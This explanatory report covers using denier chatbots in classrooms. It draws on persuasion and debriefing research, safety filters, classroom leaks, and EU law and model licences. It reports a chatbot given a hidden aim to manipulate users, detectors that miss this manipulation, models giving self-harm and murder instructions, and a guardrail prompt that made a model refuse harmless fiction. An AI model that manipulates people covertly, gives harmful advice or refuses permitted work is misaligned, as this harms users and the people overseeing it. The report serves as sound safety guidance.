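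In *Debriefing works*, people saw fake news stories and sometimes formed false memories of the events in them. When they answered questions again a week after a detailed debrief, they had fewer false memories and believed the stories less. They no longer believed most of the false memories that remained. They also found new fake stories more believable than the debunked ones. A student might likewise remember the flat-earther's argument about the oceans without finding it convincing.

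*Unringing the bell* followed people after an experiment that had led many of them to believe in events that never happened. The share who believed in the false event fell from 52% before the debrief to 6.8% immediately afterwards. Three days later, it was 8% among those who answered the follow-up.

Invented events are probably easier to retract than conspiracy theories. The researchers made the events up, so they can say with certainty that they never happened, and participants won't meet anyone who insists otherwise. But a student who half believes a conspiracy theory about vaccines may hear it again at home after the correction.

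*Just the Facts* also cites an earlier experiment in which refuting a long-held conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it, and the reduction persisted for two months with little change. But people in that experiment had gone straight to the refutation, so the result doesn't establish how long a correction lasts when it follows a skilled argument for the theory in the same session.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit carries over to new theories in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They had an AI talk to people who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. These conversations lowered belief by about 7 points in both cases, compared with a chat about something else.

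A good correction gives, at best, some protection against the next conspiracy theory. When a second gunman threatened Trump, two months after the first, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment concerned an attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation made no significant difference to beliefs about that attack (0.5 points). People who had talked to the debunking chatbot scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but this difference was only just significant, and people's experimental group seems to have partly affected whether they came back for the follow-up.

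### What makes a correction work

The debrief in the conspiracy experiments had several parts, and a school may not be able to provide them all. *Just the Facts* comes closest to showing which parts matter. Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited conspiracy believers, who rated their theory at about 81 out of 100 on average, and had GPT-4 argue against it. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

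| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI argues without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed detectably from the standard one. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims. It was just as warm as the standard version. In the other conversations too, warmth had no clear link with how far belief fell, but citing facts and credible sources had one.

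Ending the lesson with "remember, everything the flat-earther told you was wrong" is therefore a weak correction. The class needs to hear why water looking level in a bath doesn't mean the ocean is flat. The correction doesn't have to be gentle or long, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so tact or length could still have smaller benefits.

A second experiment in *Just the Facts*, using GPT-5.2, tested whether the correction has to be a conversation. A full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message written for that person lowered it by 11.8. After adjusting for the change in the group that discussed other topics, the message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%).

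A model could read each student's debate and draft one page on the claims that came up. The teacher could check the page before handing it out, which isn't possible with a live conversation. A class can also use one model to argue for conspiracy theories and another to refute them. GPT-5.2, for example, mostly wouldn't argue for them but refuted them well.

A standard handout for the whole class would probably reduce false beliefs less than a conversation would. In the Trump and Kirk experiments, the conversation lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 6 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did. Whoever writes a list can't know in advance which of the flat-earther's arguments a particular student will find convincing, especially when the character improvises.

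All of these people believed their theories before the study began. A student who has picked up a doubt in the last ten minutes should be easier to correct, but may not admit the doubt in front of the class.

### Hidden aims and everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied persuasion that people had no reason to expect. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. With some people, the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. With others, it had a hidden aim that was good for them, or no hidden aim. People rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns.

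Ratings changed by about 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts changes in either direction and includes people who talked to a neutral chatbot, so it isn't comparable with the 13.6-point rise in Study 1. The typical person's rating hardly moved in either direction. A harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds of someone moving towards the harmful belief, which is the clearest sign of manipulation. The researchers revealed the aim at the end, but they didn't ask for another rating afterwards or check whether the changes lasted.

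The more useful finding for teachers is that four existing methods for detecting manipulation or deception in text gave scores with almost no relation to how much people's beliefs changed. Shen and colleagues ran these methods on all the conversations. The best was a simple rating of overall persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Language models that tried to predict each person's final rating did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their predictions were wrong by 14 to 17 points on average.

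A school therefore can't rely on software to search the transcripts for students the flat-earther has convinced. It has to ask the students, who can rate their belief before and after the debate in less than a minute.

### When people know what the chatbot is trying to do

A flat-earth lesson has no hidden aim, and this probably makes a big difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and varied only what people saw on the screen. One group saw nothing extra, and another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

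Without a label, the chatbot moved people 12.6 points towards the policy. The AI label made no difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Showing people the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the effect to 6.3 points, with an estimated reduction for all 60 policies in the experiment. People who saw this information also reported arguing back more, and they didn't end the conversation sooner.

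A milder warning may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion (2026)* reports two studies with 3,208 people. Some of them read beforehand that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct these models to persuade or manipulate.

*Just the Facts* seems to show the opposite, since telling people that the AI would try to change their minds lowered the AI's effect by less than 2 points, which could be chance. One possible reason is that participants learned only this general aim. They didn't see the AI's instructions, and nothing suggested that it would hide anything. Another is that the AI was refuting false theories with good evidence. A warning would be ideal for a lesson if it weakened bad arguments more than good ones, but no one has compared good and bad arguments under the same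 warning.

### From the experiments to a lesson

A lesson differs from the conspiracy experiments in several ways, and they don't all make persuasion weaker.

| Difference in a lesson | Likely effect on persuasion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Students know the character is wrong | Weaker | Disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect on policy views |
| Students have to refute the character | Weaker if they succeed, perhaps stronger if they fail | On average, MindFort users became slightly more certain of the truth while arguing |
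| Students start out sure of the truth | Unclear | The conspiracy experiments left such people out |
| The character uses simple, recognisable fallacies | Weaker | No direct test |
| Students are younger and know less about the subject | Stronger | No direct test, since average ages in the experiments were 47 to 59 |
| Students meet the character many times | Stronger | No direct test |

Even students who rate a flat earth at 0 may become less sure after talking to the chatbot. A single misleading essay made unprepared MindFort users less certain of the truth, and many students have never had to explain how anyone knows the earth is round. On vaccines or green energy, a class will also include students who are unsure, and they are much more like the people in the conspiracy experiments.

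None of these experiments put participants in the position of a student who tries to refute the character and fails. Participants could agree or change the subject, and nobody expected them to win. A student who spends twenty minutes looking for a flaw in an argument and doesn't find one has some reason to think the argument is sound. This is the strongest reason to give students hints, or a character that concedes, and to correct each debate individually.

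Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, which could be a problem for long courses. The students who built chatbots in Magdeburg and Berlin spent a term with their characters' best arguments, and a warning in the first week may have had little effect by the last.

A rough calculation suggests that a single, well-run lesson is fairly safe even for unsure students. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points. If knowing the character's aim halves this rise, as it did for policy views, about 6 points would remain. The debrief in Study 2 lowered belief by 14.6 points, so a classroom version half as effective would still cancel those 6 points. This estimate assumes that the effects can be combined this simply and that adults' results apply to students, and it covers only the day of the lesson.

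To measure this instead of guessing, researchers would have to warn students, have them argue with a convincing denier chatbot, debrief them, and ask them to rate their belief again some weeks later. They would also need a comparison group that had the same debate but received no individual correction until after the final rating. Delaying the correction is hard to justify for a dangerous belief about vaccines but reasonable for the belief that the earth is flat.

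A teacher who collects ratings should look at each student's ratings as well as the class average. In Study 1, 8% of people moved 40 points or more towards the theory, equivalent to two or three students in a class of 30. A warning should make such cases rarer. If one student moves 40 points towards a flat earth and the other 29 each move two points away, the average falls slightly, so the lesson appears to have worked even though one student was persuaded.

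## Other harmful outputs, leaks from the classroom, and technical safeguards

A student arguing with a model that is playing a flat-earther may suddenly type that they want to hurt themselves. A model that denies evolution on request may go along with this just as readily. Safety training usually covers many kinds of harmful request together, so a model that hasn't had it also lacks the training on self-harm.

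When Mistral 7B came out, Paul Röttger compiled a list of 178 questions and the model's answers. According to 404 Media, which also ran its own tests, the model would give instructions for suicide and murder and explain the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing. It refused some requests, but without much of a pattern. For example, it described how to attack a woman in the street, but refused a question about beating a wife and recommended a therapist. A teacher who tries two or three dangerous questions and gets refusals therefore still knows little about how the model will answer others.

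Röttger's list shows what the model could do but not how often it did it. *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) put 100 dangerous requests to each of 15 models, and three trained people judged every answer. Twenty of the requests were about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

| Model | Unsafe answers on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Unsafe answers overall |
|---|---|---|
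| Mistral 7B | 55% | 49% |
| Vicuna 13B | 15% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% |

The Vicuna model in the table gave far fewer dangerous answers than Mistral 7B, although a larger version of Vicuna was the model that most readily wrote false news in the test by Vykopal and colleagues. ChatGPT also wrote most of the false articles it was asked for. A model that will argue for a falsehood won't always help someone hurt themselves, so a builder can look for one that does only the first.

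These were single questions to a model that had not been given a character. A denier character could give worse answers, because its prompt tells it to contradict the student. The incel chatbot from the Magdeburg and Berlin seminar is the most worrying example, since a student who writes that nobody will ever love them is raising a central incel theme. Siegert and colleagues describe no filter for such messages. Their classifier had to assign each message an intent from a fixed list, so unless a group had added one for distress, the program could have treated a plea for help as another objection.

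### Before the model replies

An input filter checks the student's message before the model receives it. The filter is often a second model that scores the text for each category of harm, and the program blocks the message if a score reaches that category's threshold. *Moderation & Guardrailing*, Mistral AI's documentation as of August 2026, describes thresholds that builders can set between 0 and 1 for each category. A threshold of 0.1 for self-harm blocks even messages with a low score, and a threshold of 1 turns the category off.

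The meaning of a message can depend heavily on its context. "I give up" can simply concede an argument about the horizon, but after a remark about not wanting to be alive it may signal a risk of suicide. Mistral AI's announcement *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) describes a filter trained to classify the last message using the conversation before it.

Filters vary widely in how much they catch. Vidgen and colleagues ran five of them on their 100 dangerous requests. GPT-4, with a prompt written for the purpose, flagged all 100. LlamaGuard, a filter from Meta, flagged 66, and Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit for rating toxic comments, flagged 34. The requests were blunter than what a distressed student will often write.

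By default, Mistral AI's filter responds to a blocked message with an error code. This is a bad reply to a student who has just asked for help, so the builder has to catch the error and show a message that a person wrote beforehand, which drops the character and tells the student whom to talk to. The builder also has to decide what happens when the filter fails. Mistral AI's service has a setting that blocks every message in that case, which is annoying in a lesson but safer than letting everything through.

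Mistral AI published a system prompt of four short sentences as a guardrail. It tells the model to help "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct declined all 175 harmful questions in the company's test. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general chat quality, fell slightly, from 6.84 to 6.58.

Outside tests gave less favorable results. In *XSTest*, the prompt raised the rate of full refusals of unsafe requests from 23.5% to 87.5%, but the model still fully answered seven of the 200. It refused to justify discrimination against Romani people but readily justified discrimination against disabled people. Vidgen and colleagues found that 10% of answers were still unsafe with the prompt.

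A denier character can't easily use the guardrail prompt, because the character has to say things that aren't true. If the model obeys the prompt's instruction to be truthful, its flat-earther starts defending the round earth. Playing the flat-earther means ignoring that instruction, and nobody knows which other rules the model will then ignore. The prompt also made the model worse at recognising fiction. In *XSTest*, the model refused to help a film director blow up a fake hospital, saying this would be unethical.

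A narrower instruction might work better, for example that the character may be wrong about the shape of the earth but must step out of the role if the student seems to be in danger. But a small model could stop following it after twenty turns of argument. The seminar's backend already swaps prompt templates when the student contradicts the character, so a more reliable option is for it to remove the flat-earther prompt when a message suggests distress. The role-play and safety instructions would then never be in the same prompt, and if the backend sends a fixed message instead, the model writes no reply at all.

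### Checking the reply

An output filter checks the model's answer before the student sees it. A harmless question can get a harmful answer, so the input filter isn't enough.

Builders who use Mistral AI's service could easily miss that the option the company recommends, custom guardrails, checks only inputs. To check the character's replies, they have to send each one to a separate moderation service and write the code that acts on the scores. Custom guardrails are also a setting in requests to Mistral AI's own servers, so a school that runs a downloaded model can't use them. It can still use the separate moderation service, but that means sending its students' conversations outside the school.

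Output filters are compatible with a denier character because each category has its own threshold. Mistral AI's filter has eleven categories, including self-harm, hate, violence and criminal activity, and none of them is misinformation. A builder can therefore set all the dangerous categories to strict and still let a flat-earther character make false claims about the horizon.

Two of the filter's categories could still cause problems. Mistral AI's definition of jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) mentions role-playing scenarios, so a denier character may trigger that category. The health category covers detailed or tailored medical advice, which a character who argues against vaccines may give, for instance by telling a student with asthma which injections to skip. If the builder switches the health category off to keep the character talking, that advice gets through too. The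 filter separates false claims from dangerous ones quite well for a flat earth but badly for vaccines, because false claims about vaccines are often dangerous themselves.

A filter with a misinformation category has a related problem. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that gives each text a single category and a severity score from 0 to 100. A builder could let through everything in the misinformation category, but a reply that tells a student to stop taking their medicine is both false and dangerous, and would get through if the filter labelled it misinformation.

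Ding and colleagues also show that changing a filter's threshold may not fully adapt it to a different definition of harm. They tested existing filters under strict, moderate and loose definitions, choosing a new threshold each time. Qwen3Guard, one of the best, was 19.2% less accurate under the loose definition than under the strict one when it judged users' messages, on a measure that counts both missed harm and false alarms. A denier chatbot needs a loose definition for some subjects and a strict one for others, so its builder should test the thresholds on real conversations from the lesson.

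Even a good filter lets some harmful answers through. Suppose 30 students each have 40 turns with the chatbot, which gives 1,200 answers. If 1% are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of those 12 lets about one through. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful answer reaches a student is about 70%. Across five such classes, a teacher would expect about six harmful answers to reach students.

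The 90% is an assumption, and real filters can be much worse. This table applies the rates that Vidgen and colleagues measured to the same 1,200 answers.

| Filter | Share of harmful answers caught | Harmful answers that reach students, out of 12 | Harmless answers blocked, out of 1,188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a purpose-written prompt | 95% | 0.6 | 143 |
| Mistral AI's moderation prompt | 75% | 3 | 737 |
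| Perspective | 18% | 9.8 | 166 |

A filter would block fewer safe answers in a flat-earth lesson than the last column suggests, because the safe answers in the test were all replies to dangerous requests, and such replies are harder to tell apart from unsafe ones. But the column still shows why a builder can't just make the filter as strict as possible, since a character that goes silent every few lines would be a poor opponent.

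The second row gives a reason to be cautious about vendors' figures. Mistral AI proposed using Mistral 7B as its own filter, which would suit a school that wants to run everything on one machine. In the company's test, 99.4% of the texts that the model passed as acceptable were acceptable, and it passed 95.6% of the acceptable texts. In the outside test, the same approach missed a quarter of the unsafe answers and blocked most of the safe ones.

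A filter's average catch rate can also hide its most serious failure. LlamaGuard caught 1% of the unsafe answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The filters in this test date from 2023 and newer ones may be better, but they could easily have similar gaps. A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers overall might stop every insult and miss every harmful answer about self-harm, leaving a student who asks about it unprotected. A builder should test that category separately.

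### Labels, access and logs

The next safeguard is an on-screen label, such as "This character is wrong on purpose." It reminds students what the exercise is, but it may be more useful for informing people who were never in the class. To reach them, the label has to be inside every reply, because a screenshot of a later message would leave out a banner at the top of the page. Anyone can still crop out the label or retype the text without it, so it prevents honest mistakes better than deliberate misuse.

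Closed access means only the class can open the chatbot, and the login stops working when the course ends. Capture the Narrative did this on a larger scale by keeping its bots on a made-up social network.

Deleting the logs protects the students more than the public, since a school can't leak files it no longer has. But the teacher needs the transcripts for the debrief, and the school needs them to find out how any harmful answer got through. A sensible compromise is to keep them until the corrections are done and any incident is dealt with, then delete them, including any copies on an outside filter's servers, though this won't remove the students' own screenshots.

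### How classroom falsehoods get out

Screenshots are the easiest way for outputs to leak from the classroom. In June 2026, Thomas and Schumann reported for Euronews, in *Uncensored AI*, on a public chatbot of the same name that its makers advertise as free of censorship. When they asked it about common European conspiracy theories, it endorsed them most of the time, often with swearing, and it denied the Holocaust. It sometimes gave a more thoughtful answer to the same question.

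How people used the answers matters more for a classroom. NewsGuard found influencers posting screenshots of the chatbot's claims, such as that the 2020 American election was rigged, as if they were evidence. Three of these influencers together had 3.4 million followers on X. Because the chatbot's answers vary, people can keep asking until they get the answer they want and post only that one.

A flat-earth chatbot is a poorer source for this trick because it plays a character and doesn't claim to reveal the truth. But without the label, its reply looks like any other chatbot's. A public demo adds to the risk because strangers can produce their own screenshots at the school's expense. Builders like public demos, and a link from a conference talk can stay live for years after everyone has forgotten it.

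There seems to be no documented case of a classroom denier chatbot leaking in this way. The closest parallel is Amelia, a purple-haired schoolgirl in *Pathways*, a British game that teaches teenagers about online radicalisation. The media literacy organisation Shout Out UK made the game with government funding. The player befriends Amelia, who shares anti-migrant disinformation and tries to recruit the player to a protest group.

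The far right adopted Amelia as a mascot in January 2026, after newspapers criticized the game. Ronald's *This cute AI-generated schoolgirl is a growing far-right meme* reports that a single post with a screenshot of the game got more than 5 million views. People made AI videos in which Amelia repeats racist slogans. The Star's *UK schoolgirl game character Amelia co-opted by far-right* (2026) describes German and Dutch copies of the character, a cryptocurrency in Amelia's name, and threats to the game's makers, which police were investigating. By March, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) had found Amelia alongside another AI persona in the Node Project's videos.

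None of the safeguards above would have prevented this. *Pathways* is a multiple-choice game, so people had written all of Amelia's lines, and there was no model to filter. The character spread online without the accompanying lesson. Matteo Bergamini, who founded Shout Out UK, told Ronald that the game was "not supposed to be played in isolation" but as part of a package with a teacher leading the discussion.

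A flat-earther is much less likely to become a political mascot than a girl in a government game who complains about migrants. Builders can still make a character harder to co-opt by giving it no face and no memorable name. The seminar banned images in the chatbots' replies to keep the contest fair, and the ban also makes this kind of reuse harder.

Some classroom falsehoods spread because the teacher intended them to. In 2008, T. Mills Kelly, a historian at George Mason University, taught a course called "Lying About the Past", in which students studied famous hoaxes and then made one. As The Morning News' *Here There Be Monsters* recounts, they invented Edward Owens, a ruined Virginian who turned to piracy in the 1870s. They filmed fake experts, wrote a blog in which a fictional student discovered Owens, and created a Wikipedia entry. A USA Today blog presented the story as fact, and more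 than 1,000 people visited the students' website. Kelly and the class confessed in December, the day after final exams ended.

In August, before his students had chosen a subject, Kelly announced on his blog that the class would try to fool people on the internet. The warning made no difference, because someone reading about a pirate had no reason to look up a history professor's blog. A warning has to appear with the false content, which is the argument for putting the label inside each reply.

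The 2012 class misled people less but did more harm to bystanders. One group invented a woman who suspected that a relative had been a serial killer in 1890s New York, and posted the story on Reddit. Readers there soon realised it was a hoax. Kelly writes on the blog Edwired that they treated two related Wikipedia entries as proof of the hoax, although both were accurate and carefully researched by the students. Wikipedia's editors later deleted both entries, and some of its administrators discussed blocking the whole university. The Morning News quotes the historian Andie Tucher, who objected that such a course may teach 15 students something but does nothing for the millions who already struggle to tell what is true online.

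A lesson with a denier chatbot doesn't need any of this, since only the student has to hear the lie. Kelly's students had to write the blog and stage the expert interviews themselves, but a language model could now write the blog and the interview scripts in an afternoon. A similar course today would therefore need a much firmer rule about what students can share outside the class.

The last way harmful material can leak from the classroom is through reused code. A team that publishes its chatbot for other teachers also publishes the prompts that keep the character arguing. Someone could delete the success message and the debrief and use the rest on strangers. Zugecova and colleagues withheld their code for a similar reason. Whether a seminar should also withhold its code depends on how much the code would add to what such a person already has.

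### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a use adds beyond what is already possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the tool − expected harm without it

The result of the subtraction depends on who might cause or suffer the harm, because people differ in what they could do without the tool.

A classroom flat-earther built on public weights gives a competent propagandist almost nothing new. Mistral 7B is already available, and 404 Media explains that the company released it as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another, so it stays available as long as one person keeps sharing it. The propagandist can write a system prompt in ten minutes and has no use for a character designed to lose arguments. Publishing the seminar's code would save this person an afternoon at most.

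A public demo adds a little more risk, because people who couldn't set up a model themselves can use it too. But they can already use Uncensored AI, which gives ruder replies and doesn't concede points.

Defenders of open models argue that when a language model gives dangerous advice, it only repeats what is already on the internet. 404 Media agrees that the information is online but points out that it is harder to get there. When its reporter asked Google how to kill a wife, the first result was a domestic violence hotline, whereas Mistral 7B suggested methods.

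The calculation therefore comes out differently for the distressed student, who would never have downloaded the weights, even though they were public. Without the lesson, that student might have typed the same sentence into a search engine or a mainstream chatbot, and would probably have got a helpline number. With the lesson, the student types it into something the school provided, and in the test by Vidgen and colleagues, more than half of Mistral 7B's answers on such subjects were unsafe.

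The fairest comparison is with the same lesson on a safety-trained model. That model will probably play a flat-earth believer, so using one with little safety training adds a risk to students for little benefit. An incel character may need the model with little safety training. It is also the character that a student in distress is most likely to encounter, so a school that builds one should have the input filter and the human-written message working before anyone starts on the character's personality.

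## Laws, licences, provider policies and ethics review

A university in the EU can build a chatbot that denies climate change without anyone's permission, but it has to follow the AI Act and the terms on which it got the model. If it turns the lesson into a study, an ethics board will normally have to review the plan first. A school also has to follow guidance on children. Most of these rules restrict deceiving people rather than generating false text, so it matters a lot whether the students know what they are talking to.

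### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the main date for the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

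Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* points out that Article 50 requires openness about AI and doesn't restrict what people use AI for. It therefore doesn't stop a chatbot from arguing for a flat earth.

The Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system and put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. A university that runs its own flat-earther chatbot is therefore normally both, even if another company made the model. It's less clear who the provider is if students put a course project online under their own names.

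| Rule | Does it apply to a classroom flat-earther? | What the university has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | Yes, unless it is obvious | Show a notice at the start of each session |
| Mark generated text so that software can detect it | Probably | Add a marking method, or check that the model has one that works |
| Label AI text published to inform the public | Not to replies that only the student sees | Label any transcripts it publishes for that purpose |
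| Ban on harmful manipulation | Yes, but an open debate is unlikely to break it | Take care with health topics and vulnerable students |
| Support for staff's AI literacy | Yes | Help the staff who run the chatbot to understand it |
| High-risk duties | Only if its scores help to decide something like an exam result | Comply from 2 December 2027 |

The first duty is easy to meet. The European Commission lists education among the settings where chatbot users must be told they are dealing with an AI, and wants notices for children to be in language they can understand. A notice hidden in the terms of use doesn't count. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, calling the chatbot an "assistant" isn't enough either, but a permanent badge beside the input box would be. The notice is worth including even when the teacher has just introduced the chatbot, because regulators are supposed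 to read the exception for obvious cases narrowly and one line of text is easy to add. Games with fixed dialogue, such as *Bad News*, probably fall outside this duty because they don't generate their replies.

Article 50 of the Act only requires the notice to tell students that they are talking to an AI. A university can comply without telling them that the AI is wrong on purpose, which is the warning that would protect them most. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an AI label alone didn't make a chatbot less persuasive.

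Marking the text so that software can detect it is harder. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, a provider can rely on marks built into the model if it can show that they work, but a 2023 model such as Mistral 7B is unlikely to have any. The firm also describes an exemption for outputs that stay inside an organisation behind access controls. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* words this exemption more narrowly, for "closed loop industrial and product development environments", so a university shouldn't rely on it, even for a password-protected seminar. The grace period for systems already on the market before August also ended on 2 December 2026.

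The duty to label published text matters once teaching material is made public. A university that posts a chatbot's case against vaccines on its public website as information for readers must label it as AI-generated, because the text concerns public health. The exception is text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum for such a review. A reviewed article that quotes and corrects deliberately false text might pass a fact-check, but the false text can hardly pass on its own, so the simplest solution is to label it.

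If students in the EU took a course like Kelly's "Lying About the Past", used a language model to write a false story on a matter of public interest and published it as fact, they would have to label it as AI-generated, which would give away the hoax. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, but the exemption probably wouldn't cover students doing coursework under a university's authority.

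National authorities enforce most of these rules, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Omitting the notice in a seminar is unlikely to lead to a fine anywhere near that size. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation of the Act.

### When a persuasive chatbot becomes illegal

The AI Act bans manipulation only when several conditions are all met. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, under which the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes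 significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A denier character may meet the first condition, since its builder tells it to use misleading arguments. It should not meet the others in a lesson where students know the character is wrong and a false belief about the shape of the earth would do little harm. A vaccine denier is a harder case. If a student with asthma believed it and refused an injection, that would be a harmful health decision, and the teacher's good intentions might not be a defence, because the ban covers effects as well as aims. An open warning and a prompt correction make that outcome less likely and make it hard to argue that the system impaired anyone's ability to decide.

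A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. It also applies only if the system distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, but it doesn't require a deceptive technique. This ban is therefore a greater concern for schools than for universities.

In the Magdeburg and Berlin seminar, one group's chatbot scored how civil its users were. The Act bans systems that infer emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Scoring typed words is probably allowed, because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A version of the chatbot that detected anger in a student's voice would probably be illegal.

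Some groups also used a language model to judge what the user had said. This raises no legal problem if the judgement only triggers a success message. But the European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use, so a school that turned the character's belief level into a mark would have many more legal duties from December 2027.

### Research, teaching and open models

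The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but it has no general exemption for teaching. For example, the European Commission says that researchers studying whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation don't have to reveal the AI. If anyone also uses the system for another purpose, the Act's transparency duties apply to that use.

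A randomised trial of two flat-earth chatbots could therefore run without the notice, but a teacher who reused one of them the following term would have to add it. A course that teaches students and also collects data doesn't have research as its sole purpose. A further exemption for development work before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so students who try out an unfinished chatbot on the public can't assume it applies to them.

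The Act relaxes some rules for open models, but this does little for those who teach with them. A developer that only publishes a model's parameters has no Article 50 duties, because a model on its own isn't a complete AI system. A separate part of the Act also exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. But if a university builds a chatbot around the model, Article 50 applies to the chatbot, even if the university gives the code away.

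The European Union's July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), eased one duty on universities. They must now support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff reach a particular level. For a denier chatbot, useful support would include showing staff some of its worst replies before the first lesson.

### Licences and usage policies

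The AI Act applies whichever model a builder picks, but developers' own terms vary widely. Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, even commercially. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence and keep the copyright notices. The licence doesn't restrict what the model is used for, so generating misinformation for teaching needs no exception.

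Meta's Llama models come with a licence and an acceptable use policy. The policy forbids using the models to intentionally deceive or mislead others, including by creating or promoting disinformation. It has no exception for teaching or research. A classroom debate with a chatbot playing a flat-earther still seems compatible with the policy, because students who know the character is wrong aren't being misled. Letting the same chatbot post in a public forum would clearly break the policy.

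The Llama 4 licence does not give individuals living in the EU, or companies based there, rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. All the Llama 4 models Meta released are multimodal. The licence doesn't make clear how this affects universities, but a student living in the EU couldn't simply download one of the models for a course project.

Companies that run models on their own servers set usage policies and can change them at any time. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids using its services to manipulate or deceive people, or to get round its safeguards. As with Llama, a debate in which everyone knows the rules looks acceptable. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 is stricter. It forbids false or misleading information about medical, health or science issues, whether or not the reader knows that it is false. Read literally, that covers a model playing a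 vaccine denier, and perhaps one playing a flat-earther.

| Model or service | Main limit on misinformation | Exception for teaching about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None in the licence | Not needed |
| Llama | No intentional deception, including disinformation | No |
| OpenAI's services (October 2025) | No manipulating or deceiving people | No |
| Anthropic's services (September 2025) | No false health or science information, among other limits | No |

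Anthropic probably doesn't mean to ban a lesson on spotting pseudoscience. In Kanke's tests, the company's model almost never refused a debate coach who asked for examples of fallacies. But teachers have no right to this tolerance, and should ask for written permission before building a course around a vaccine denier.

Model licences are also harder to enforce than hosted providers' policies. Meta can end a user's licence, but it cannot see what a downloaded model writes on a school's computer. A hosted provider processes every message and can suspend the account in the middle of term. This is another practical reason to prefer a downloaded model for a seminar on a sensitive topic, though it doesn't justify ignoring the licence.

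*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents Apertus, an open model from Switzerland's public research institutions. Apertus was released under a permissive licence, together with its training code and data preparation scripts. Its limits are instead in the Swiss AI Charter, the developers' principles for how the model should behave. The charter lists nine classes of harm, one of which is "Propagating or Failing to Correct Dangerous Misinformation". A model playing a vaccine denier does both while it stays in character.

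The Apertus licence allows a teacher to build the character, but the model's principles discourage it. A builder would have to test how strongly those principles affect a role-play. A flat-earther might be acceptable, since the harm category concerns *dangerous* misinformation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also warn that Apertus may still produce toxic or invented content and should not be deployed without further alignment and testing for the particular use.

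### Consent, deception and debriefing

Ethics review, unlike any of these terms, requires researchers to ask students whether they want to take part. Before a study on people begins, a committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) reads the plan and weighs the risk to participants against what the study might find out.

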